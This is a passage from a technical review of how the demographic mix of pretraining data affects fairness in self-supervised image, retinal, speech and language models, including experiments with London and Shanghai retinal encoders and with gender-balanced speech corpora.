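If a pattern found only in a small group ranks low, as direction 3 did, an encoder would learn it late or not at all. This is an inference, since neither paper studies groups of people. The ranking also differs from one based on raw variance, because these methods train the encoder to keep whatever survives cropping and recolouring. A mark that distinguishes members of a small group could therefore rank above a more common one that survives these changes less well.

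### What frequent examples teach about rare ones

In the PCA example the groups have nothing in common, which is unrealistic for people. If the majority has a variance of just 0.5 along direction 3, the weighted variance there becomes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, which is more than along direction 2. PCA then keeps direction 3 when the minority is 10% of the data, and the minority's regret disappears.

Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* that something similar happens in practice. They built balanced and imbalanced subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. In the main imbalanced version, the most common class had about 250 times as many pictures as the rarest, which had five. On each subset they pretrained one network with MoCo v2, a contrastive method, and another with the class labels, keeping the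 number of pictures equal. They then trained a linear probe with balanced labels, tested it on all 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned the networks on four other tasks (recognising birds, cars, aircraft and pets). With 116,000 pictures, the accuracies in per cent were as follows.

| Pretraining | Test | Balanced corpus | Imbalanced corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Linear probe, same classes | 50.4 | 49.5 |
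| With labels | Linear probe, same classes | 54.3 | 52.9 |
| MoCo v2 | Fine-tuning, other tasks | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| With labels | Fine-tuning, other tasks | 76.6 | 75.5 |

Across five corpus sizes, imbalance lowered the probe's score by 0.3 to 1.4 points after MoCo v2 pretraining and by 1.4 to 3.2 points after supervised pretraining. After fine-tuning, the effect of imbalance ranged from a 0.2-point loss to a 0.4-point gain for MoCo v2, while the networks with supervised pretraining lost 1.1 to 1.6 points.

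The proposed explanation is that labels narrow what a network learns. A network trained to tell two frequent classes apart needs only the features that separate them. A self-supervised network is trained without labels, so it also learns other ways in which the frequent pictures vary, and some of these may distinguish a rare class. Liu and colleagues proved this for a small artificial case in which two frequent classes differ along one direction and both vary widely along a second, and the rare class lies along the second. Labelled training nearly ignores the second direction, while self-supervised training recovers it from the frequent classes.

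They also constructed images to test the idea. Five frequent classes had 5,000 images each, with the labelled object in the left half and half of a random picture on the right. Five rare classes had ten images each, with the left half blank and the object on the right. They froze the encoders and trained a probe on 25,000 labelled images of the rare classes. The probe's accuracy was 70.1% after contrastive pretraining and 44.3% after labelled pretraining. The design favours this result, since the frequent images contained thousands of right halves to learn from. The experiment shows that the mechanism works when common data contain features useful for recognising a rare group, but it doesn't show how often common data contain them.

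However, another of their measurements shows that the encoder partly memorised the images from rare classes, a small-sample problem that sharing features does not remove. With 5,000 images in each frequent class and 50 in each rare one, they compared the pretraining loss on training images with the loss on new images. The difference was 0.035 for frequent classes and 0.081 for rare ones. In a balanced corpus, it was 0.038 and 0.037 for the same classes.

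Other results suggest that self-supervised pretraining is more robust to imbalance than labelled pretraining, but still affected by it. Yang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning or Self-supervised Learning?*, varied the ratio between the most common and rarest ImageNet classes from 1 to 25 while keeping the corpus size roughly constant. After fine-tuning, both kinds of pretraining lost accuracy on all four tasks, and labelled pretraining lost more. The largest difference was in detecting COVID-19 on lung scans, where self-supervised pretraining lost 4.3 points and labelled pretraining lost 6.5. That test had only 203 scans, so 4.3 points is about nine scans. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) treats a ratio of 100 as an obstacle for SimCLR, another contrastive method, on small images. Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues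 (2026), in *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, used an image generator to add variants of pictures from thinly covered parts of a corpus, then continued pretraining. Their method had the best average across seven tasks of those they compared, which suggests that coverage matters.

Results for rare object classes may overstate or understate the effect of rarity on a demographic group. Photographs of women and men share far more than photographs of teapots and buses, so a small group of people should gain more from the majority's examples than a rare class of object does. But the details that matter for a group may be fine ones, such as how a rash looks on dark skin, and an encoder can do well on average without learning them. The accuracies in the table are also averages over all classes, so a fall of 0.9 points could mean a fall of nine points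 in the rarest hundred classes and none in the rest. Experiments that vary the shares of demographic groups provide more direct evidence.

### A solvable model of two groups

In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when a classifier gains or loses by learning from two groups together. Their model is supervised and linear, so it describes a probe better than pretraining, but it separates causes that are confounded in real datasets.

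The model treats each of the two groups as a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. The clouds have different centres and may have different widths. Each group has its own linear rule for labelling its points, for example as patients whom a drug helps or does not help, and the two rules may agree completely, partly or hardly at all. A single linear classifier learns from all the labelled points without knowing which group each point belongs to. The group gap here is the ratio of the two groups' accuracies, and a ratio below 80% counts as strong bias.

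When the correct rule for predicting labels differs between two groups, a single classifier cannot satisfy both rules, and it fits the larger group better. Bias can appear even when both groups follow the same rule and a perfect classifier for everyone exists. This happens when labels are correlated with group membership and the groups differ in size, and the bias is worse when data are scarce.

Groups with equal shares of the data had equal accuracy only when their clouds were equally wide. A group whose members vary more needs more examples, so its accuracy can still be lower when the dataset is balanced. A tightly clustered group could have the higher accuracy even with only 10% of the data. The number of examples from a group is therefore a poor guide to how well a dataset covers it, as the face photographs also suggested.

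Sarao Mannelli and colleagues then tested whether the small group would do better with its own classifier. At a 10% share, it usually did worse. If the two groups' rules were similar enough and the dataset was not too small, training on both groups gave the small group higher accuracy than training on its own data alone. The larger group also gained at intermediate dataset sizes, though this gain vanished when data was plentiful. This positive transfer corresponds to the dot product in the gradient formula. The more alike the rules are, the more each group's examples help the model learn the other's rule. Removing majority data to balance a corpus can therefore hurt the minority.

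*Bias in Motion* (2024) studied the same model during training and found that different properties of the data produce bias on different timescales, so the size of a gap may depend on when training stops.

### Objectives that favour even clusters

In many image methods, the loss on one picture depends on the other pictures in its batch, the few hundred or thousand that the encoder processes together. For these methods, each group's loss is only approximately separate from the others', as we have assumed so far.

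The easiest way to give two copies of a picture similar features is to give every picture the same features, so the loss also needs a term that spreads the features out. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proved that in several popular methods (VICReg, SwAV, MSN and, under further assumptions, SimCLR) this term favours features that divide the data into clusters of roughly equal size.

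MSN shows how this works. It assigns each picture to clusters with certain probabilities, averages these over the batch to get p̄, and rewards a high entropy

H(p̄) = −Σⱼ p̄ⱼ log p̄ⱼ

which is largest when all clusters are equally full. With two clusters, a feature that splits the batch in half earns 0.69, while one that separates a 10% group from everyone else earns 0.33. Using more clusters softens the penalty, since a 10% group could fill ten clusters out of a hundred, but the pull towards even splits remains.

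Assran and colleagues pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs to see what an encoder discards. The digits were mildly imbalanced, with the most common appearing about three times as often as the rarest. After pretraining with the usual preference for equally sized clusters, images with similar features often had different digits, so the encoder had discarded the digit. When they changed the preferred cluster sizes to match the digits' frequencies, the encoder kept it.

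Another experiment, on ImageNet, changed how batches were filled. One version drew each batch from 960 classes, the other from only eight classes for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg. Over the whole of training, each image was equally likely to appear in either version. With fewer classes per batch, accuracy fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg. It barely changed for a masked autoencoder (0.1 points) or data2vec (0.8), neither of which uses batch statistics in its loss. This shows that the choice of objective can determine whether imbalance matters, although the experiment changed the batches rather than the corpus, and two-class batches are far more extreme than any demographic skew.

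A more realistic test used iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs in which some species are far more common than others. Matching the preferred cluster sizes to the species' true frequencies raised accuracy on that dataset from 29.1% to 32.1%, and results improved on five other tasks. But developers would rarely know these frequencies, and a wrong guess can reduce accuracy. When the researchers applied a preference for uneven clusters to ImageNet, which is nearly balanced, accuracy on the iNaturalist task fell by 19.9 points.

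The effect on a small group of people depends on which feature the encoder drops. Dropping one that only marks group membership might do no harm, but if the feature also carries medical information, such as skin pigmentation in a test for skin cancer, the model could become less accurate for that group.

### Group membership in the features

Encoders often keep information about group membership, even though they aren't trained to. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, examined 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients in a New York health system. They passed each slide through a frozen self-supervised encoder and trained a separate classifier on the features to recognise the patient's sex, age group or self-reported race. The classifier was more powerful than a linear probe because it learned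 which parts of a slide to weigh most heavily.

Averaged over organs, the AUROC was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. For sex, it varied by organ from 0.594 in the pancreas to 0.970 in the stomach. For race, it was highest in skin, at 0.793.

Balancing the groups in the classifier's training lowered the averages by only 0.006 to 0.018, so unequal group sizes seem to explain little of its performance. It also recognised White patients less well than Black patients, even though White patients supplied more training cases. Differences in disease between groups seem to explain little too, since comparing patients only with others who had similar diagnoses lowered the averages by about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age. Chen and colleagues caution that the remaining signal could come from the tissue itself or from circumstances such as which patients doctors choose to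 biopsy.

None of this shows that a diagnostic model built on the same features would use a patient's sex or race, as they also point out. Suppose an encoder produces two features, z₁, which tracks a disease, and z₂, which tracks sex. A probe for sex can succeed by putting all its weight on z₂, even if a probe for the disease puts all its weight on z₁. Whether the disease probe uses z₂ depends on its own training, and in particular on whether sex helps to predict the labels it learns from. To find out, a researcher has to change or remove the information about sex and see whether the diagnoses change. Even if they do, using sex may be legitimate when the disease really does differ between the sexes.

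An encoder can represent a group poorly even when its features make the group's members easy to identify. In the PCA example at a 10% share, every member of the minority has the features (0, 0), while the majority's features are spread out. A classifier that looked for exact zeros would identify the minority almost perfectly, even though the features retain no differences among its members. Whether fine-tuning can recover those differences depends on how much it changes the encoder.

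## Experiments that change a group's share of the pretraining data

Having a small share of the pretraining data should hurt a group mainly when the encoder cannot learn what it needs for that group from other groups' examples. Researchers have tested this by pretraining encoders on corpora with different mixes of age, sex or ethnicity and then adapting them in the same way. In one experiment, the mix of ages changed which patients a retinal model worked best for, but the mixes of sex and ethnicity had no such effect. In speech, the balance of women and men affected results on some tasks, mainly when one sex was almost absent.

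### Twin models from London and Shanghai

Zhou and colleagues took their London photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital and their Shanghai photographs from a diabetes prevention programme that screened people in the community. They pretrained a masked autoencoder and a DINOv2 model on each corpus, so each London model has a Shanghai counterpart. The corpora are equal in size but differ in who was photographed and how many of them were ill.

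| | London | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | 45.9% White, 18.7% Asian, 9.2% Black, 26.2% mixed, other or not reported | All Chinese |
| Diabetic retinopathy (damaged blood vessels) | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| Diabetic macular oedema (swelling near the centre) | 3.0% | 0.08% |

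The Shanghai and London corpora differ much more in age and ethnicity than in sex. The share of young patients is almost 19 times as large in Shanghai as in London, while the share of old patients is 14 times as large in London. The Shanghai corpus contains no White or Black patients. The share of women is only 1.4 times as large in London.

The choice of corpus made little difference to average performance across all patients. Zhou and colleagues adapted the encoders to detect the two eye diseases and to predict a stroke within three years, using patients from each city who had been excluded from pretraining. None of the 12 comparisons on Shanghai patients showed a significant difference. On London patients, the London encoder was significantly better in three of 12 comparisons, all for stroke, which has subtler signs in the retina than the eye diseases.

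The encoders' relative performance varied with patient age, which the averages did not show. On 10,014 London photographs labelled for the two eye diseases, the Shanghai encoder did consistently better in patients under 40 and the London encoder in patients over 70. Between those ages they performed similarly. For diabetic retinopathy with a linear probe, the Shanghai encoder's AUROC was 0.073 higher in the young group and 0.047 lower in the old group. The AUROC for old patients minus the AUROC for young patients was therefore 0.12 higher with London pretraining than with Shanghai pretraining.

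The London corpus still contained about 13,600 photographs of people under 40, more than many medical datasets hold in total. The Shanghai corpus had about 252,000. A model can therefore perform worse for a group than it would if the group's share were larger, even when the group has thousands of examples.

For ethnicity, performance did not follow a group's share of the pretraining data. The Shanghai encoder was pretrained on data from no White patients, yet in one test for macular oedema its AUROC among London's White patients was 0.111 higher than the London encoder's. In a test for retinopathy, the London encoder did significantly better than the Shanghai encoder among Asian patients. Very few of the hospital's Asian patients were Chinese, which makes this second result less surprising.

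The difference of 0.111 is larger than either of the age differences above, so we cannot tell from size alone whether a difference comes from the composition of the pretraining data or from something else that distinguishes the twins. The evidence for an effect of age is that the difference had the same direction for both diseases and both pretraining methods, with a linear probe and with full fine-tuning.

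The Shanghai encoder also did better for women in some tests, although women made up a smaller share of its corpus. That share was still 36.8%, or about 333,000 photographs, so the experiment could hardly show what happens when women are scarce. The ethnicity result is a more demanding test, because the Shanghai corpus included no White patients.

### Other differences between the twins

The London encoder did worse than the other encoder on young patients, although all the subgroup tests used London photographs. The two corpora come from different cameras, and if an encoder does better on photographs from cameras in its pretraining data, the London encoder should have had an advantage at every age. A difference between the sites could produce this pattern only if it affected young and old patients differently.

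The mix of diseases in the corpora might explain the result. A person under 40 who attends an eye hospital probably has an eye problem, while most young people in a community screening programme are healthy. The encoder pretrained on the Shanghai corpus may therefore have learned what a healthy young retina looks like, which would help it recognise disease in young patients. If so, adding more young patients from an eye hospital might not bring the same benefit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the mix of diseases.

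The two sets of photographs also differ in the number of people they came from. The Shanghai programme had 79,284 participants, so its photographs average at least 11 per person. The London photographs came from a database of 353,157 patients. Repeated photographs of the same eyes add less variety than photographs of new ones, but this would have put the Shanghai encoder at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain that encoder's lead among the young.

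The significance tests use five fine-tuning runs per encoder, so they account for random variation in fine-tuning but not in pretraining. The agreement between the masked autoencoder and DINOv2 makes it less likely that the results are due to chance in pretraining, although both pairs of encoders were pretrained on the same two corpora. The results also measure only how well the models rank patients. Zhou and colleagues leave performance at the thresholds a clinic might use to future work.

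### Age and the anatomy of the retina

Zhou and colleagues suggest that age mattered because it changes the retina more than sex or ethnicity does. They used software that measures the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye. One measure, the fractal dimension, describes how intricately the vessels branch. Among London patients, it differed significantly between age groups for both arteries and veins, even when they compared only Asian women. They found no significant differences between ethnic groups once they controlled for age and sex in this way. The sexes differed only in the fractal dimension of the veins.

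They also plotted the encoders' features with t-SNE, which places similar photographs close together on a flat map. The age groups occupied visibly different regions. Women and men were mixed, and so were the ethnic groups, except that some White patients appeared apart from the rest in the masked autoencoder's plot.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only one of the three attributes showed a clear effect, so anything that sets age apart from the other two would explain the result equally well, such as the fact that the contrast in age was much larger than the contrast in sex. The maps are also a poor test of what an encoder has learned, because a two-dimensional map shows only the strongest patterns among hundreds of features, and a classifier can often find information that forms no visible cluster. The software's measurements describe shape, so they would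 miss differences in the colour of the retina.

### Adding synthetic young patients

A better test is to change the age mix and see whether the gap changes. Zhou and colleagues trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, on 200,000 age-labelled Shanghai photographs of people under 40. They used it to create 300,000 synthetic photographs with the same spread of ages and combined these with 604,170 of the real London photographs, which kept the total at 904,170. By calculation, the share of young patients rose from 1.5% to about 34%, and the share of patients over 70 fell from 52% to about 35%.

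They pretrained a new encoder on this mixture with DINOv2 and compared it with the London original. The new encoder was significantly better for retinopathy in young patients, both after full fine-tuning (p = 0.02) and with a linear probe (p = 0.033). They report no such improvement for macular oedema. Overall accuracy was similar, apart from differences in two of the linear-probe tests.

The new encoder saw a third fewer real London photographs, so the gain cannot come from extra data. The gain also remained after full fine-tuning. Developers might therefore be able to correct a skewed corpus without waiting for more young patients, provided they can find enough real photographs from this group to train the generator.

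The test does not isolate age, however. The generator imitated photographs of young people from Shanghai, so it probably also copied the look of Shanghai's cameras, its patients' ethnicity and their generally better health. Any of these could have contributed to the gain. A useful control would add 300,000 synthetic photographs of middle-aged people from Shanghai. If an encoder pretrained with those photographs improved just as much for young London patients, the cause would have to be something other than age.

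### Women's and men's voices

Speech researchers had run similar controlled comparisons several years earlier, on a much smaller scale. In *Don't Speak Too Fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) pretrained encoders on 100 hours of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. They used two pretraining methods. APC predicts the next stretch of sound from what came before, and TERA restores altered parts of a recording. The researchers varied women's share of the recordings from none to all in seven steps and drew at least three random samples for each step. The repeats matter because TERA's results varied noticeably between samples with the same mix.

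Meng and colleagues then trained linear models on the frozen features for five tasks. Encoders pretrained on speech from only one sex usually did worst overall. When the pretraining data included a small amount of speech from the other sex, most encoders did as well as those pretrained on a balanced mix, and sometimes better. Meng and colleagues conclude that speech encoders are robust to gender imbalance.

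That conclusion comes from scores averaged over women and men. When the two were scored separately, accuracy for each sex fell rapidly in two tasks as the other sex's share of the pretraining speech rose. The effect appeared with both methods in identifying the speaker, and with APC in recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Only the pretraining data had changed, so this is bias transfer. Including 10 to 20 hours of women's speech in an otherwise male corpus was enough to close the gap between female and male speakers. The mix had little effect on emotion recognition.

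In the same experiment, Meng and colleagues pretrained one set of encoders on the 100 hours of speech with the most words per minute and another on the 100 hours with the fewest. The encoders pretrained on slow speech were better at recognising the intent of spoken commands. TERA scored 49.9% after pretraining on slow speech and 44.9% after fast speech, while APC scored 65.1% and 62.9%. There was no clear difference in phoneme recognition or speaker identification. Doubling the speed of the recordings without changing their pitch reduced performance on every task. TERA's accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 46.2% to 32.4%.

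Speaking rate could differ between demographic groups, such as older and younger speakers, though it is not itself a demographic attribute. These tests measured accuracy for all speakers together, so they cannot show whether pretraining on slow speech helps slow speakers in particular. However, they show that features can depend on speaking rate, which a count of women and men would not measure.

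*A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (2022) compares French encoders pretrained on speech from women only, men only or both. The researchers used wav2vec 2.0, a contrastive method, and tested the encoders on transcribing and translating speech. When they fine-tuned the whole encoder for transcription, single-sex pretraining gave worse overall results than pretraining on both sexes. When they used the encoder only to supply features, the results were mixed, and balanced pretraining was not always best. The relative difference between women's and men's scores changed little in either case.

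So an unbalanced corpus can make a model worse for everyone without widening the gap between groups. The single-sex encoders received fewer training updates than the balanced one, which may explain some of their lower accuracy. The shorter training is less likely to explain why the gap changed so little, because it would have had to cancel out an effect of the sex mix.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because encoders have grown so much. WavLM, a later and widely used model, was pretrained on 94,000 hours of speech. A group with a one per cent share of that would contribute 940 hours, more than nine times the total used to pretrain Meng and colleagues' encoders. If the amount of speech from a group matters more than its share, imbalance may do less harm at the larger scale. The two studies don't provide enough evidence to tell, and they covered only women and men, not children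 or people with different accents.

Later work has mostly examined encoders that were already pretrained. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues trained emotion classifiers on the features of 15 speech encoders, using six labelled datasets. With one Mandarin dataset, the classifiers' F1 score for happiness was about 29 points higher for women, and their F1 score for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men. These gaps were similar for every encoder they reported. With an English dataset that used the same emotion categories, the gaps were about 1 and 3 points. The labelled data therefore seem to have determined most of the gap. The encoders differed in method and size as well as corpus, so the study cannot rule out a smaller effect from the gender mix of the pretraining data.

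English makes up 15.9% of the speech used to pretrain XLS-R, a multilingual encoder, and Catalan makes up 0.16%. In *Language Bias in Self-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Storey, Harte and Bell (2025) fine-tuned XLS-R for single languages and kept only the largest 10% of its weights each time. The weights kept for Catalan overlapped more with those kept for English (80.8%) than with those kept for Spanish (78.8%), although Catalan is much more closely related to Spanish. They conclude that the encoder builds on what it learned from its most common languages. However, the difference in overlap is only two percentage points, and they could not test whether the language mix caused it because they did not pretrain a version with less English.

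### Comparisons of medical encoders

In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned six image encoders, five of them ready-made, to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays. Three were pretrained on X-rays and three on everyday photographs. The labelled X-rays came from CheXpert, where 78% of the patients were White, 15% Asian and 7% Black. They tested the models on a sample balanced by group, with each disease equally common in every group.

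Khan and colleagues combined the predictions of the encoders pretrained on X-rays and, separately, those of the encoders pretrained on photographs. The combined X-ray predictions had a higher average AUROC (0.816 versus 0.804) but wider gaps between the sexes (0.014 versus 0.008) and between the best and worst served races (0.031 versus 0.029). Encoders pretrained on X-rays tended to do better than average on White and Asian patients, while those pretrained on photographs tended to do so on Black patients. All six encoders did worse on women than on men.

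Khan and colleagues attribute much of the racial difference to the skewed X-ray collections used in pretraining. To test whether the labelled data were responsible instead, they fine-tuned the encoders again on equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients. The differences shrank, but in most cases the encoders pretrained on photographs still had smaller gaps than those pretrained on X-rays. This suggests that part of the difference comes from pretraining. It does not show that the racial mix is the cause, because replacing photographs of everyday objects with X-rays changes nearly everything about the corpus. Most of the X-ray encoders were also pretrained on CheXpert images, which come from the same hospital as the fine-tuning and test data.

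One of their smaller experiments comes closer to separating the effect of dataset size from that of demographic composition. They pretrained masked autoencoders on 30% of CheXpert and on all of it. If the smaller set was a random sample, the two had nearly the same demographic mix. Using the full set reduced the sex gap only from 0.0153 to 0.0149, and the race gap from 0.0286 to 0.0285, so more data of the same kind barely helped the worst-served group catch up. Adding a second collection of X-rays to CheXpert reduced the sex gap further, to 0.0129, but that changed the source of the images as well as their number. To test the effect of racial mix, researchers can vary it within one hospital's data, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with a race-balanced subset of X-rays.

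Seth and Pai, in *Does the Fairness of Your Pre-Training Hold Up?*, compared two collections of skin images with different mixes of skin tones. They pretrained encoders on each collection, using two masked-image methods and four methods that match altered copies of an image, then trained each encoder to recognise skin conditions in the same or the other collection. They measured fairness by the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which the model predicted a condition across skin tones. The table gives the average change in this difference compared with training without self-supervised pretraining. A negative number means the rates became more equal.

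| Pretraining methods | Fine-tuned on | Pretrained on Fitzpatrick17k (more dark skin) | Pretrained on ISIC-2019 (less dark skin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images | Fitzpatrick17k | +0.003 | +0.002 |
| Masked images | ISIC-2019 | −0.017 | −0.035 |
| Altered copies | Fitzpatrick17k | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Altered copies | ISIC-2019 | +0.008 | +0.010 |

Seth and Pai conclude that including more under-represented groups in pretraining makes the model fairer, but their figures do not consistently support this. The more diverse collection gave more equal rates in two of the four comparisons and less equal rates in the other two, and most of the differences are smaller than the spread between individual models. The collections also differ in size and in the conditions they cover (114 in Fitzpatrick17k and eight named ones in ISIC-2019).

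Their measure would be hard to interpret even with matched collections. If a condition really is more common among people with light skin, a perfect classifier will predict it more often for them and receive a worse score than one that predicts it equally often for both groups. Equal rates can also hide unequal accuracy, since a model could make the right number of positive predictions for people with dark skin but assign them to the wrong patients.

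### Balanced scans with labels

Researchers can also choose the demographic mix directly by generating synthetic images. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated chest scans for each combination of sex, age group and diagnosis (COVID-19 or normal). One synthetic set copied the mix in the real training data, and the other had 2,000 images for each of the 20 combinations. They pretrained a classifier on each set and then fine-tuned it on real scans. Unlike the retinal and speech encoders, these classifiers learned from diagnoses during pretraining, so the experiment does not test self-supervised pretraining.

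Pretraining on the balanced set worked much better. Ibrahim and colleagues measured performance in each of ten sex and age groups with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. After balanced pretraining and fine-tuning on just 585 real images, the classifier averaged 0.83 across groups and scored 0.52 in the worst one. A classifier trained only on all 58,499 real images averaged 0.78 and scored 0.17 in its worst group. Pretraining on the set that copied the real mix gave an average about 0.12 lower than balanced pretraining, whatever the number of real images used for fine-tuning.

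Dataset size cannot explain this, because the balanced set was smaller (40,000 images against 58,499). But balancing also made COVID-19 equally common in every group. If the disease was more common in some groups of the real data, a classifier pretrained on a set with the same mix could learn to use signs of age or sex as evidence of COVID-19. Self-supervised pretraining uses no diagnoses, so the encoder cannot learn this shortcut at that stage, though a probe trained on its features might learn it later.

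The balanced set may also have been poorly balanced by age. A separate classifier recognised the intended age group in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images checked, compared with 20% for guessing among the five groups. It recognised the intended sex about 85% of the time, and the diagnosis was almost always recognisable. The balanced diagnoses may therefore have contributed more than the balanced ages. The generator was also trained on a large set of real scans that seems to have been the test set in this comparison. That could have given both synthetic sets an advantage over training on real data alone, though it would not explain the difference between them.

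Balanced pretraining kept its advantage even when Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned on all the real data, which were as skewed as before. They used a tenth of the original learning rate, which tends to preserve what a network has learned, so more aggressive fine-tuning might have erased more of the advantage.

### Scarcity and variation together

If composition matters only for attributes that visibly or audibly change the input, it should matter for women's and men's voices. In the speech experiments, imbalance was harmful only when one sex was very scarce in the pretraining data. Encoders pretrained on only one sex became worse at some tasks for the other, but including 10% to 20% of the missing voices was enough to prevent this.

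The retinal results fit the same pattern. People under 40 made up 1.5% of the London corpus and people over 70 made up 3.6% of the Shanghai corpus, and predictions for each group were worse with the encoder pretrained on few of its members. Women made up more than a third of both corpora, and the results for them did not follow their share. However, scarcity did not always lead to worse predictions, since the Shanghai encoder performed well for White patients even though its corpus included none. Perhaps White and Chinese patients' retinas are alike in the features that matter for these two diseases, while young and old patients' retinas are not.

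A group would then lose accuracy when it is scarce and also differs from the majority in ways that matter for the task. This agrees with the argument from the average loss, but the explanation was fitted to a handful of results after the fact and still needs to be tested separately. Researchers could gradually reduce the share of young patients in the pretraining data from one hospital's archive, then do the same for women. If the explanation is right, accuracy for young patients should fall after a much smaller reduction than accuracy for women.

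Variation can also produce a gap that has little to do with a group's share of the corpus. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) trained linear models to transcribe English from each layer of seven self-supervised encoders. Error rates were highest for children and non-native speakers, and the gaps began in the first layers. Women and men had almost the same transcription error rates. The pattern was similar whether an encoder was pretrained on English, 53 languages or only French.

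The French encoder is the most informative of these because it was pretrained on no English speech. A shortage of non-native English speakers relative to native ones therefore cannot explain why it performed worse on non-native speech. A shortage is harder to rule out for children, who may be scarce in all the corpora. Herron and colleagues conclude that the bias arises in pretraining and is hard to remove, since the gaps were about as large after they fine-tuned the encoders for transcription. Their conclusion is compatible with the French result if some speech is harder for the encoders to represent whatever the mix of speakers in the pretraining data.

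Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition*, examined the features to find out why the models recognised some groups less accurately. For each speaker, they took 30 examples of the same phoneme and measured how far each lay from its three nearest neighbours. The examples were more scattered for speakers from the groups recognised less accurately. Training the linear model only on speech from a disadvantaged group sometimes helped that group, but the same groups almost always still had the worst results.

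Scattered features could result from children pronouncing a sound less consistently than adults, or from the encoder representing children's sounds less precisely even when they are equally consistent. If children's pronunciation varies more, they would need more than an equal share of the recordings to reach the same accuracy, as in Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' model, where a group with a wider spread did worse on balanced data. If the encoder is the cause, more children's speech in pretraining might help, and a controlled pretraining comparison could test this.

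## How associations between groups and traits pass from corpus to model

A group can appear often in a corpus but mostly in certain roles. Learning which roles go with which group helps a model predict the corpus, so the model picks up these associations during pretraining even though nobody labels them. Researchers have traced them from text into language models and from captioned images into CLIP models, mostly by testing the pretrained models directly.

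### Co-occurrence as a training signal

Most current language models learn by predicting the next word. At each position in a text, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the word that actually follows. Suppose "The nurse said that" occurs 100 times in a corpus, followed 80 times by "she" and 20 times by "he". If the model gives "she" probability p and "he" probability 1 − p, its average loss on these sentences is

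−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.8, the frequency in the corpus. The result is the same whether that frequency reflects the make-up of the profession or writers' assumptions about it.

The text a model produces can be more one-sided than its corpus, even if the model has learned the frequencies exactly. If "she" is the next word in 80% of the corpus's examples of a sentence, a program that picks words in proportion to their probability will also write "she" 80% of the time, but one that always picks the most probable word will write it every time.

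Matching images to captions also depends on co-occurrence. Suppose training presents an image v with its own caption and several random captions from the corpus. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption t is the right one is proportional to P(t | v) / P(t), its probability given the image divided by its overall frequency. CLIP makes that probability proportional to exp(v·t / T), so the loss is lowest when

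v·t / T = log [P(t | v) / P(t)] + a constant

where the constant is the same for every candidate caption. If women appear in 80% of the pictures captioned "nurse" but only 40% of all pictures of people, a picture of a woman is twice as likely as the average picture of a person to have that caption. Training therefore moves the features of "nurse" towards those of pictures of women.

### Pointwise mutual information

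The logarithm in the last formula is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption. For two words a and b, it is

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the share of sentences that contain both words. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often.

Take an invented corpus of 1,000 sentences, with "she" in 200 of them, "he" in 400 others and neither in the rest.

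| Word | Sentences | With "she" | With "he" | PMI with "she" | PMI with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 40 | 24 | 8 | 1.58 | −1.00 |
| engineer | 30 | 5 | 10 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

For "nurse" and "she", the calculation is log₂[0.024 / (0.04 × 0.2)] = log₂ 3 = 1.58. "Engineer" occurs with "he" twice as often as with "she", but its PMI is the same with both, because "he" is twice as common in the whole corpus. A language model trained on this corpus would still tend to write "he" more often than "she" after "engineer", because its predictions would reflect how common each pronoun is overall as well as which words it occurs with, whereas PMI adjusts for overall frequency.

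PMI is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs in just one sentence, which happens to contain "she", has a PMI of 2.32 with "she", higher than that of "nurse".

### Swapping pronouns late in pretraining

Changing the text and training again directly tests whether a corpus causes an association. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models and tools to reconstruct the exact text used at each training step. They could therefore return to an earlier point in training and repeat the rest with one change to the text.

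Researchers repeated the last 7% of pretraining for models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

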